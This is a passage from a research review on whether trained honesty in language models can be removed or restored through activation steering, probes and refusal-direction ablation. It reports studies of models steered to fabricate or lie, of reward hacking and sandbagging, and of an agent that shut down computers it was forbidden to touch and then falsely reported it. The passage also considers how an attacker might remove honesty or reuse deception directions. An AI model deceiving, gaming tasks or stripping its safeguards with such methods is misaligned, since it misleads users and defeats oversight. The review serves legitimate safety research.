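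The study covers one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios. Luikham checked 120 of the judge's ratings by hand and agreed with it 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% of the time on omission. The judge sometimes counted an answer as an omission because it left out a detail the user did not need. These errors are too small to explain a rise of nearly 80 points in fabrication, but they make the omission scores less certain.

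### Weaker and less specific effects

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also steered a model away from honesty. When told to lie, Llama-3.1 8B was honest 20% of the time, and steering it towards lying reduced this to 0%. Because the prompt alone had already made the model dishonest most of the time, the experiment shows that steering can make a lying model lie more consistently, but not that it can make an honest model lie.

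Steering the model less strongly towards lying lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 61.3% to 57.1%. Some of the additional errors might have been lies rather than the result of lost knowledge, but the score alone doesn't show which.

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that could push a model towards or away from honesty. The training used pairs of prompts that differed in the words "honest" and "dishonest". Clark then tested the model on everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with values such as loyalty or self-interest. In OLMo-3 7B Think, the average score for honesty-related answers moved from 0.0 to −0.2 in one direction and to +0.6 in the other. These scores are logarithms of odds, so an answer that started at a probability of 50% would move to about 45% or 65%.

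Even that small effect was not specific to honesty. Clark included arithmetic questions as controls, and their score moved from 0.1 to −0.3 and +0.7, at least as far as the honesty score moved. In Gemma 3 1B, the adapter changed 29.9% of the answers about honesty and 47.0% of the answers to the control questions. The dilemmas are also about what someone should do, so a model could recommend a white lie without telling the user anything it internally represents as false.

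Adding a fixed direction, without training, changed none of Gemma's answers in the same test. Clark also compared versions of OLMo-3 7B saved at successive stages of training. Steering worked less well as instruction and safety training progressed, with the score falling steadily from 1.8 to 0.3, compared with 31.2 for Gemma. In the branch trained mainly on reasoning, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4. Safety training might make honesty harder to steer, but all the OLMo scores were low and the two branches differed in more than their safety data.

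In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two copies of each of five small models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones, and used the difference between their average activations as a "dishonesty" direction. Adding this direction to the correctly trained copy gave no reliable evidence that it caused wrong answers. In Llama-3.1 8B, adding the direction raised the error rate from 53% to 80%, but subtracting the same amount also raised the error rate, to 78%. Much of the steered text that Zolfaghari inspected consisted of a few repeated tokens, so the intervention had probably damaged the model instead of changing its honesty.

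The direction also depended heavily on the wording of the questions. A classifier based on it separated the two copies almost perfectly on the original questions, but did little better than chance after Zolfaghari rephrased them. The training rewarded wrong answers without requiring the model to keep track of the right ones, so the resulting errors are not necessarily lies. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion from the steering, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether trained honesty can be removed.

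In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, a behaviour related to dishonesty in which a model does well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. They gave Qwen3.5 27B programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. They then found a direction by contrasting reasoning in which the model chose to cheat with reasoning in which it declined to. When they translated this direction into words, one end gave "trick" and "disguised" and the other gave "confirm" and "correct", which suggests some overlap with deception.

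Steering away from cheating reduced it, including in tasks outside programming. The choice of contrast also matters. The directions for cheating and for declining to cheat partly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, perhaps because both kinds of reasoning occur just before the model commits to an action. A direction found by comparing cheating with all other reasoning would have included this shared part. An honesty direction could have the same problem if the dishonest examples involve hard decisions and the honest ones do not.

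### Steering towards honesty

More studies have tried to make models honest than to make them lie. Huan and colleagues' direction could also make models more honest. Steering with it raised the honesty of the model they had told to lie from 20% to 60%, and lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. They also built a simulated salesperson, which had to sell a product with known faults over three rounds of conversation. Steering made it more honest but reduced its sales, though it still sold more than salespeople that were prompted to be equally honest.

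*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) reports the widest set of tests. The researchers prompted a model with scenarios in which it had made a specific mistake in earlier work, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user asked about it. The honest and dishonest versions of each prompt differed only in a closing instruction to report the mistake or to deflect the question. The researchers obtained an honesty direction from 50 scenarios and tested it on 112 others.

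They compared three ways of steering with the direction. One adds a fixed amount of it to every activation. The other two change an activation only if its component along the direction is below a threshold that separates honest from dishonest answers. Suppose the threshold is 2 and an activation has a component of 0.5. The "target" method raises the component to a chosen value typical of honest answers, such as 5, while the "mirror" method in its basic form reflects it across the threshold to 3.5.

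| Llama-3.3 70B | Honesty under the dishonest instruction (out of 100) | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Fixed amount | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

*Results from Herbster and colleagues. With the honest instruction, the unsteered model scored 93 for honesty.*

All three methods recovered much of the honesty that the dishonest instruction had suppressed, though none matched the honest prompt. The gains on the MASK benchmark are more informative because the researchers did not design its scenarios and because it compares each answer with the model's own belief. These gains were largest on questions about known facts and smaller on questions about statistics. The target method had the best honesty scores, but it lowered the MMLU score by over 16 points.

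Herbster and colleagues cite an earlier test, from 2025, in which steering reduced dishonesty by only 15%, compared with the 60% they achieved on MASK. They attribute much of the difference to their better contrasting prompts and more careful choice of where to intervene. A weak result from one honesty direction may therefore be due more to how the researchers found that direction than to the model.

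The same direction also worked on lies that no prompt had asked for. Herbster and colleagues had copies of the model play a version of Among Us, a game in which two impostors win by deceiving the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's share of wins from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The researchers attribute the increase to honesty and say that neither method measurably reduces capability. The second claim contradicts their MMLU result for the target method, so some impostors steered with that method may have lost because they played worse. The mirror result is therefore better evidence that honesty caused the losses.

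In another test, the researchers trained the model further on risky financial advice, which reduced its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering it with the honesty direction from the original model, using the target method, raised the score to 79.4%, so the direction evidently still worked after the extra training. A developer could use this to correct a damaged model, but if deception directions also keep working after further training, an attacker could reuse one on later versions.

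These experiments do not show how easily someone could remove trained honesty, because in the main experiment a normally honest model lies when the prompt tells it to, and steering cancels the effect of that instruction. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens of the answer and not those of the prompt, the honesty score with the target method fell from 77 to 42, which suggests that steering works partly by weakening the instruction itself. The direction may therefore control how strongly an instruction to deceive affects the model, and an honest model given no such instruction may not depend on the direction at all.

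Herbster and colleagues steered models only towards honesty, so their results don't show what steering away from it would do. Success in one direction may not carry over to the other. A strong enough push can make a lying model honest even if its ordinary honesty depends on several mechanisms, all of which an attacker would need to defeat to make it lie.

### The stability of honest and deceptive answers

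*Think Before You Lie* suggests that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones, which flipped more easily when researchers added random noise to the activations or reworded the question. One can picture honest answers as a wide valley and deceptive ones as a narrow hollow near its rim, so a random nudge can easily knock a ball from the hollow into the valley but will rarely do the reverse.

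Luikham's control experiments are partly consistent with this. When the model had an incentive to deceive, an average of 35% of the answers that the judge had rated as fabrications became honest under random steering. Random steering barely increased fabrication on the same kind of prompts. But Luikham selected the fabricated answers for their high fabrication scores, so any disturbance was more likely to lower those scores than to raise them. When the prompt told the model to fabricate, random steering left most of the lies in place. Lies may therefore be fragile mainly when a model tells them without being asked.

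If the pattern holds more widely, random damage to a model would not usually make it dishonest. But the pattern would offer little protection against someone who can choose the steering direction, as Luikham's results for fabrication show. Clark also looked for an asymmetry under deliberate steering and found no general resistance to dishonesty. Steering against trained behaviour often damaged the text sooner, but only 8% of questions showed a consistent asymmetry when Clark repeated the training from different random starting points. Some Qwen models were slightly easier to steer towards dishonesty than towards honesty.

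### Why deleting an honesty direction might not produce lies

A chat model that no longer refuses can fall back on answering the question, as it has learned to do for almost every other request. A model that is no longer disposed to be honest has no equally obvious fallback. To lie about the capital of Australia, for example, it has to avoid "Canberra" and find a plausible wrong answer.

Huan and colleagues observed some of this extra work. When they told Llama-3.1 8B to lie about Australia's capital, its intermediate layers produced candidates such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" while it was still processing the formatting tokens before the answer. Disabling some of the computation at those tokens often made the model tell the truth. It did not use the tokens in this way when it answered truthfully. On questions that the model normally answered correctly, switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention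 heads reduced lying to about the model's usual error rate.

So deletion can remove lying, and this model seems to tell the truth by default. An attacker trying to remove honesty would need the opposite result. But the prompts in this experiment asked for lies about simple facts, and a model with its own reason to deceive might behave differently.

Deletion and negative steering could have different effects. Suppose a model has one signal for honesty and another for its motive to deceive, and lies whenever the motive signal exceeds the honesty signal by more than 1. The honesty signal is normally 3.

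| Honesty signal | Ordinary question (motive 0) | Question with an incentive to lie (motive 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 3 | tells the truth | tells the truth |
| Deleted, 0 | tells the truth | lies |
| Reduced by 6, to −3 | lies | lies |

Deleting the honesty signal leaves ordinary answers truthful, because the model still has no reason to lie. The model lies only under pressure, so an experimenter who asked only ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that the signal did not matter. Strong negative steering makes the model lie with or without pressure. Luikham's experiments are closer to negative steering, since they add a deception signal instead of deleting an honesty signal.

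Models might also tell the truth by default and represent only the intention to deceive. A difference in means between honest and dishonest prompts would then mostly capture that intention, and deleting this "honesty direction" would make lying harder. Consistent with this, Herbster and colleagues found that in Llama-3.3 70B, activations for neutral text were near or below the threshold between honest and dishonest answers, so ordinary answers did not carry a strong signal on the honest side. Their direction may distinguish admitting a mistake from concealing it more than it measures everyday honesty.

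Omission is the form of dishonesty most likely to behave like a missing refusal. A model can leave out an inconvenient fact without inventing anything, and Luikham's unsteered model already scored 49.7 for omission when it had an incentive to deceive, compared with 6.2 for fabrication. An edit that weakened honesty might therefore make a model less forthcoming long before it made the model state falsehoods, and a test that counted only false statements would not detect the change.

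None of the experiments described here deletes an honesty direction from the weights of a model trained to be honest and then measures whether the model lies. Such a test would need to establish the model's beliefs before and after the edit, to distinguish lying from lost knowledge. It would also need questions with and without an incentive to deceive, and deletions of random directions for comparison.

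## What probes show about where truth and lying are represented

Probes read a model's activations without changing them. They take fewer resources than steering, and researchers have run many of them to test whether a model has one representation of truth or several. The answer matters for removing honesty because one direction is easier to delete than dozens. But it can't settle whether honesty can be removed, because a model may contain information about truth that doesn't affect whether it answers honestly.

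### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, a researcher labels a set of statements as true or false, runs the model on each and records an activation, usually the one at the last token or an average over the model's answer. The probe gives each activation x a score:

score = wᵀx + b

The weights w form a direction in activation space, and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until true statements score high and false ones score low. Researchers then test the probe, with w and b fixed, on new statements from the same domain, such as other facts about cities, and often on statements from a different domain. A probe that works only in the domain it was trained on may have learned a quirk of the training examples.

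The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half (Vicidomini, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, 2026). If two true statements score 5 and 3 and two false ones score 4 and 1, three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect, and a value near 0 means the probe separates the classes well but ranks them backwards.

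Probes might pick up wording instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training classifiers on the words alone. One trained on statements about cities and their negations got 50% right on negated statements about Spanish translations, which is no better than guessing. Earlier probes on the activations of two Llama-2 models had scored 96% and 99% on the same transfer, so wording alone cannot explain how well these probes carry over to new topics.

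### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran the widest test of transfer, mainly on Llama-3.3 70B. They collected statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
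- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

They also used existing tests of deception, including one about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

They added two kinds of lying to these. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a multiple-choice science question to learn its own answer. They then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled that a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They labelled the true statements as lies, because the user in this case expects falsehoods.

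Every probe scored above 0.95 within its own domain. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked on one another's domains and on most of the deception tests, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe for expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to rank true and false statements backwards. But a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well in each domain as the best individual probe.

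A common direction may therefore exist even when probes transfer poorly, because training on one domain may not find it. But that direction may not represent a general notion of truth. Suppose a model stores factual truth in one entry of its activations and the absence of sycophancy in another. A probe that adds the two entries would work in both domains even though the model has no shared representation of them. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. They also warn that a new type of deception could evade even a broadly trained probe, since they trained theirs on examples from every domain on which they tested it.

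The two domains where transfer failed also have the most debatable labels. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that switches its answer may have changed its belief rather than lied. Consistent with this, the model switched less often when it was more confident in its first answer. Under the MASK definition, a model that says something it believes is not lying, even while playing a dishonest character. The scores on the expectation-inverted examples fit neither a probe that tracks literal truth, which would score near 0, nor one that tracks the user's expectations, which would score near 1.

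### Sycophantic lying before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues then compared chat models with their base models, the versions that exist before post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying moderately well in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, with an AUROC of 0.74 in both. In the chat versions, the scores fell to 0.62 and 0.59. The directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth were also further apart. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily.

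They suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other. It also suggests that an honesty direction estimated from plain facts could miss sycophancy, the form of dishonesty that chat training makes most likely.

### Comparing directions

Ordinary cosine similarity poorly predicted whether two probes would transfer. In Ying and colleagues' data, the directions for definitional and empirical truth were nearly at right angles, yet a probe for one scored 0.99 on the other. This happens because activations vary along only a small share of the available dimensions, here fewer than 100 of 8,192. Probe weights along the remaining dimensions barely affect any score but count fully in the cosine.

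Ying and colleagues corrected for this with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it:

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Two probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 0.1. If the first entry has a variance of 100 and the other two 0.01, both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first entry, and the corrected cosine is 0.999. Across pairs of domains, the corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, and the ordinary one explained 56%.

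This is a reason for caution when inferring from a near-zero cosine that two honesty directions are distinct. The same caution applies to the nearly orthogonal fabrication directions in Llama-3.1 70B.

### Dependence on the examples, the layer and the prompt

Probes can also fail on new material because training gives weight to the wrong features. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1 8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then broke the role-play activations into 100 components and searched for the ones that transferred best. A probe limited to about 14 components, with its weights still learned only from role-play, scored 0.929 and 0.832 respectively. The search used labelled examples from the new domains, so these scores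 show what is possible with such examples rather than how well a monitor would detect unfamiliar lies. The components that transferred were not the ones the original probe had weighted most heavily.

Probe results also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the early layers of Llama-3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other statements of that form. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0. Perhaps the early layers represent whether the city and country match, which makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

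Vicidomini found the same reversal in Qwen2.5 1.5B. A direction from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. Combining the affirmative and negated directions raised the score on negated facts to 0.954.

Harder tasks gave weaker and less general truth directions. Probes could read simple facts in early to middle layers, but the correctness of arithmetic only in later ones. Poulis and colleagues also used counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, but one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was present along a different direction.

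When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions they found for simple facts were almost orthogonal to those they had found without the question. They used the ordinary cosine, which may exaggerate the difference, but the probes also transferred poorly between the two prompts at some layers. An attempt to delete an honesty direction could therefore fail just because the experimenter estimated the direction under a different prompt.

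Models also may not represent truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one line. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third class for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no grounds to accept or reject. Across 16 open models, they found that truth and falsehood were encoded asymmetrically and that the third class had its own signal. A probe with only two classes must label statements in the third class true or false, and may do so with high confidence.

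Steering an activation away from "true" therefore doesn't necessarily move it to "false". It might move it to where the model represents not knowing, and the resulting error would not be a lie.

### Finding many directions by projecting them out

To find out how many directions carry information about truth, researchers use iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a probe to separate true statements from false ones.
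2. Delete the component of every activation along the probe's direction, as in directional ablation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until new probes do no better than chance.

The activations contain nothing along the directions already deleted, so each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Ying and colleagues first did this with all their domains together. Each of the first five directions predicted truth well across the domains. The first of these was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% on insider trading. After removing the directions that several domains shared, they repeated the procedure in each domain separately. Most of the new directions predicted truth well in their own domain but were close to chance in the others.

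They used a related method, concept erasure, to find directions that some kinds of truth share but others don't. Concept erasure edits the activations so that no linear probe can predict a chosen property. After they erased one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds still worked in their own domains, but some no longer transferred to other domains where they had worked before. The kinds of truth therefore seem to share directions in overlapping groups, with a few directions common to nearly all kinds and others specific to one.

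Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted many more deception directions in *Caught in the Act*. They had models argue for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions, then projected out one deception direction after another until probe accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B. They acknowledge that arguing for an assigned answer may not amount to real deception.

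These results show that truth remains readable after deleting any one probe's direction. A single truth signal can produce this pattern, so the results don't establish that the model stores truth many times over. Suppose the first entry of an activation is a truth signal (1 for true, −1 for false) plus a background quantity, such as a measure of sentence length, that is either 2 or −2. The second entry contains only the background.

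| Statement | Activation | First entry minus second | After deleting that probe's direction | After deleting the difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, background 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) |
| False, background 2 | (1, 2) | −1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| True, background −2 | (−1, −2) | 1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) |
| False, background −2 | (−3, −2) | −1 | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) |

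The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the background and separates true statements from false ones perfectly. Deleting this probe's direction leaves some of the truth signal. A new probe that adds the two entries that result gives the true statements scores of 5 and −3 and the false ones 3 and −5, for an AUROC of 0.75. So two directions at right angles both predict truth, although the model has only one truth signal. Deleting the difference in means, which here lies along the first entry, removes the signal in one step.

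The number of rounds therefore depends partly on the kind of probe. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression, which often gives weight to entries that only help cancel noise, and they note that iterative projection is not an ideal way to erase a concept. Finding 20 or 100 directions doesn't show that there are that many mechanisms, although the differences between domains suggest that some of the directions reflect separate signals.

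*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a more informative version of the method, in which researchers remove information from the activations, let the model continue from what is left, and check whether its behaviour changes. One such study tested whether BERT, an older language model, uses information about where a relative clause begins and ends when it chooses a singular or plural verb. Neither Ying and colleagues nor Boxo and colleagues deleted their directions and then measured whether the model lied.

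### Detecting lies and preventing them

Ying and colleagues tested some of their directions by steering Llama 8B with them. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question, they measured how steering changed the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

Directions specific to one domain raised the log of the correct-to-wrong probability ratio by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%. The domain-specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

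So the direction that detected falsehood most widely made the answers worse. This may be because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which has little to do with these questions. The direction specific to sycophancy made the answers even worse. Another possibility is that the general direction is only a sum of narrower ones, and the model uses only those. The effects were small, and the questions measured accuracy, not honesty.

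Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, found a clearer gap between detection and control in a setting where the model actually gave false reports. They gave AI agents simulated office tasks in which one action was forbidden. In one episode, Muse-Glimmer 30B shut down a group of computers that another team had reserved. It asked for permission only afterwards, and when the owner refused, it reported that the shutdown could not go ahead.

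A probe on the activations just before the report could predict such lies, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88 in the version the researchers used for steering. But steering against the probe's direction did not reduce lying. In one test the share of false reports went from 79% to 81%, and at the greatest steering strength it rose from 73% to 84%.

Fayyazi and colleagues then built an honesty direction in a different way. They had the model write many reports from the same point in an episode and subtracted the average activation of the lying reports from that of the honest ones. Because the task and its history were identical, the subtraction left only differences between the reports. Steering along this direction cut false reports from 71% to 44%, while a random direction of equal strength left them at 69%. In a direct comparison, 67% of reports were false with random steering and 45% with honesty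 steering.

The forecasting direction and the honesty direction had a cosine similarity of −0.009, about what one would expect from two random directions. This is weaker evidence than it looks that detection and control differ, because two versions of the forecasting probe, trained on different halves of the data, also had a cosine similarity of only −0.02 even though both had learned the same task. The better evidence is that, of the forecasting and honesty directions, only one reduced lying.

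Even the honesty direction had a narrow effect. The researchers tested it in only one model, where it garbled some reports and made many longer. It reduced lies that followed a belated request for permission, but in episodes where the lies usually took other forms, the share of false reports rose from 48% to 60%. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that different kinds of dishonesty have partly different directions.

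*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) suggests that the gap between probing and steering is general. In every model tested, the most accurate direction for probing a concept was not the best one for steering it, and the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means. This held in 59 of 60 comparisons for truthfulness and sentiment at different layers.

In the two-entry example, the best probe subtracts the background, so adding its direction to an activation raises the first entry but also lowers the second, which has nothing to do with truth. A later layer might then respond as if the sentence had a different length. Adding the difference in means changes only the first entry.

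However, using the difference in means doesn't always work. In Fayyazi and colleagues' experiments, a difference in means between separate episodes made the model stop producing usable reports, and only the comparison within episodes worked. In a small run in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), adding a direction for the model's knowledge had no usable effect. Strongly subtracting one of Luikham's deception directions, which came from the answers instead of the prompts, raised fabrication from 6.2 to 35.8.

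A probe can still help prevent lies by triggering an intervention. Fayyazi and colleagues used another probe to flag unauthorized actions before the agent carried them out. The first flag in an episode triggered steering, and later ones sent the proposed action to an approver. Across three models, the share of episodes in which the agent committed a violation and then gave a false report about it fell from 9.6% to 1.1%, mostly because the agent committed fewer violations.

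### What readable directions imply for removal

Suppose iterative projection finds 20 directions that each predict whether a model is being honest. At least three arrangements would produce this result. The model might have one honesty signal that leaves traces in 20 directions, so deleting the right direction would be enough to remove honesty. It might add 20 signals together, as in the sum rule for refusal, so deleting one or a few could also be enough. Or it might have 20 redundant signals, and an attacker would have to delete all of them. Only the last arrangement would make honesty hard to remove, and a probe cannot distinguish it from the other two.

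Information can also stay readable in a model after the behaviour that normally goes with it is gone. Models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned to accept harmful requests still represented those requests as harmful. Similarly, a model whose honesty an attacker had removed would still have to represent its lies as false, since otherwise they would be errors rather than lies.

A truth direction may be the wrong target for removing honesty, because most of the probes described here detect whether a statement is true, not whether the model is disposed to say what it believes. Deleting every direction that carries truth would probably make a model worse at telling true statements from false ones, so it would become inaccurate before it became dishonest. To remove honesty but keep the knowledge, an attacker would need to find whatever links the model's beliefs to its answers. Probes can easily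 read truth from the activations, but we can infer little from this about how many directions that link depends on.

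## Whether removing refusal also changes honesty

Deleting the refusal direction might also change a model's honesty if the two behaviours rely on some of the same components. Suppose a developer has trained a model not to discuss a massacre, and someone then deletes the direction behind that refusal. The model might now give the true account. It might instead give a false account while still representing the true one, which would be dishonest. Or the edit might have damaged the model's stored information about the event, which would make a false account an error rather than a lie.

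### The fall in TruthfulQA scores

Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on all 13 of their models before and after weight orthogonalization. The table shows results for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 43.1 → 43.0 | 30.0 → 29.7 | 41.7 → 37.1 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
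| Yi 6B | 63.2 → 62.6 | 40.6 → 39.0 | 50.1 → 44.2 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 36.9 → 36.8 | 11.1 → 10.8 | 45.8 → 40.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 47.5 → 46.8 | 23.1 → 22.7 | 45.3 → 41.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 65.8 → 65.0 | 75.9 → 74.3 | 51.7 → 48.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |

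*Scores before and after the edit, from Arditi and colleagues.*

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. MMLU scores fell by about 0.5 on average. Within every family, the larger models lost less.

Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edited models had become less cautious. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which safety training teaches models to handle carefully. One question is why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The unedited Llama-3 8B replied that the government does not lie about this and that no conclusive evidence links UFOs to aliens. The edited model still wrote that there was no definitive proof, but instead of correcting the premise, it suggested why governments might hide the truth, such as fear of panic.

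The example is only suggestive, because the models answered multiple-choice questions without their usual chat formatting. The edit might have damaged the models' knowledge, or the models might still have represented the right answers but chosen popular falsehoods, which would be a loss of honesty. The researchers did not check the models' beliefs the way the MASK benchmark does, so the scores do not show which happened. The stable MMLU scores make a general loss of knowledge unlikely, but they do not rule out damage to the particular facts that TruthfulQA covers.

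Arditi and colleagues also note that earlier researchers saw TruthfulQA scores fall after removing safeguards by fine-tuning. This suggests that the scores fall because the model loses its safety behaviour, not because of anything specific to deleting a direction.

### Sycophancy, hallucination and deception

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse fewer harmful requests, to hallucinate less (make fewer false or unsupported statements), or to show less social bias. They used 18 datasets to measure how steering toward each goal affected the other behaviours. Two of their five steering methods delete a direction, and the other three add a multiple of a direction.

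They summarized the unintended changes as a root mean square. If one score falls by 10 points and another rises by 2, the result is √((10² + 2²)/2) = 7.2 points. The harmful share is the fraction of the sum of squares that comes from changes for the worse, here 100/104, or 96%.

| Behaviour measured while steering against refusal | Unintended change (points) | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, including sycophancy | 12.9 | 99% |
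| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 92% |
| Misconceptions and altering a user's opinion | 6.6 | 30% |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | 72% |
| Social bias | 2.8 | 88% |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 93% |

*Results from Siu and colleagues, combining five methods and three models.*

Social behaviours changed about three times as much as when the researchers steered against hallucination (4.2 points) or bias (3.7). Sycophancy grew significantly worse, as did the tendency to prolong conversations by feigning friendship. The sycophancy test bears directly on honesty, because the judge, GPT-4o, looked for "even slight dishonesty" that reinforced the user's existing views. But a model that stops contradicting its users may just have become less cautious. The test had only 110 prompts and cut answers off after 64 tokens. Siu and colleagues treat its results as trends rather than precise measurements.

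The closest the benchmark comes to testing deception is "sneaking", which measures whether a model changes the meaning of a user's opinion when asked to rephrase it. Siu and colleagues group this test with TruthfulQA, and most changes in that group were improvements, which seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' result. This may be because an unedited model softens an offensive opinion when rephrasing it, while a less cautious model repeats it faithfully. If so, the same loss of caution could lower one honesty score and raise another.

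The averages probably understate the side effects of successfully removing refusal. Three of the five methods hardly worked against refusal. In trial runs, models edited with them complied with at most 7% of harmful requests, compared with 54–80% for the two methods that delete a direction. Siu and colleagues also rejected any edit that greatly changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. Without this check, the unintended changes often more than doubled. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that edited models could pass a similar check and still lose capabilities.

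The side effects also varied between models. Moral judgement and explicit bias became much worse in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause but did not test this.

### Optimism and stated confidence

Removing refusal can change a model's judgements even on a task that gives it nothing to refuse. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had models play the research director of an investment fund and predict whether stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for weight orthogonalization aimed at refusal.) Fafuła compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, which never refused the task, with copies from which a third party had removed refusal. All four models read the same analysts' reports, and each made five predictions for each of 60 stocks in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions.

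| Effect of the edit | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words of concession such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

*Results from Fafuła.*

The increase in optimism is the best-supported finding, because Fafuła registered the hypothesis in advance and the increase appeared whether the market rose or fell that week. The word counts come from a sentence in which each model had to argue against its own decision. They are more exploratory, because Fafuła chose the list of words only after the run. Fafuła also registered the hypothesis that the edited models would state very low confidence less often, but it failed because all four models almost never stated very low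 confidence.

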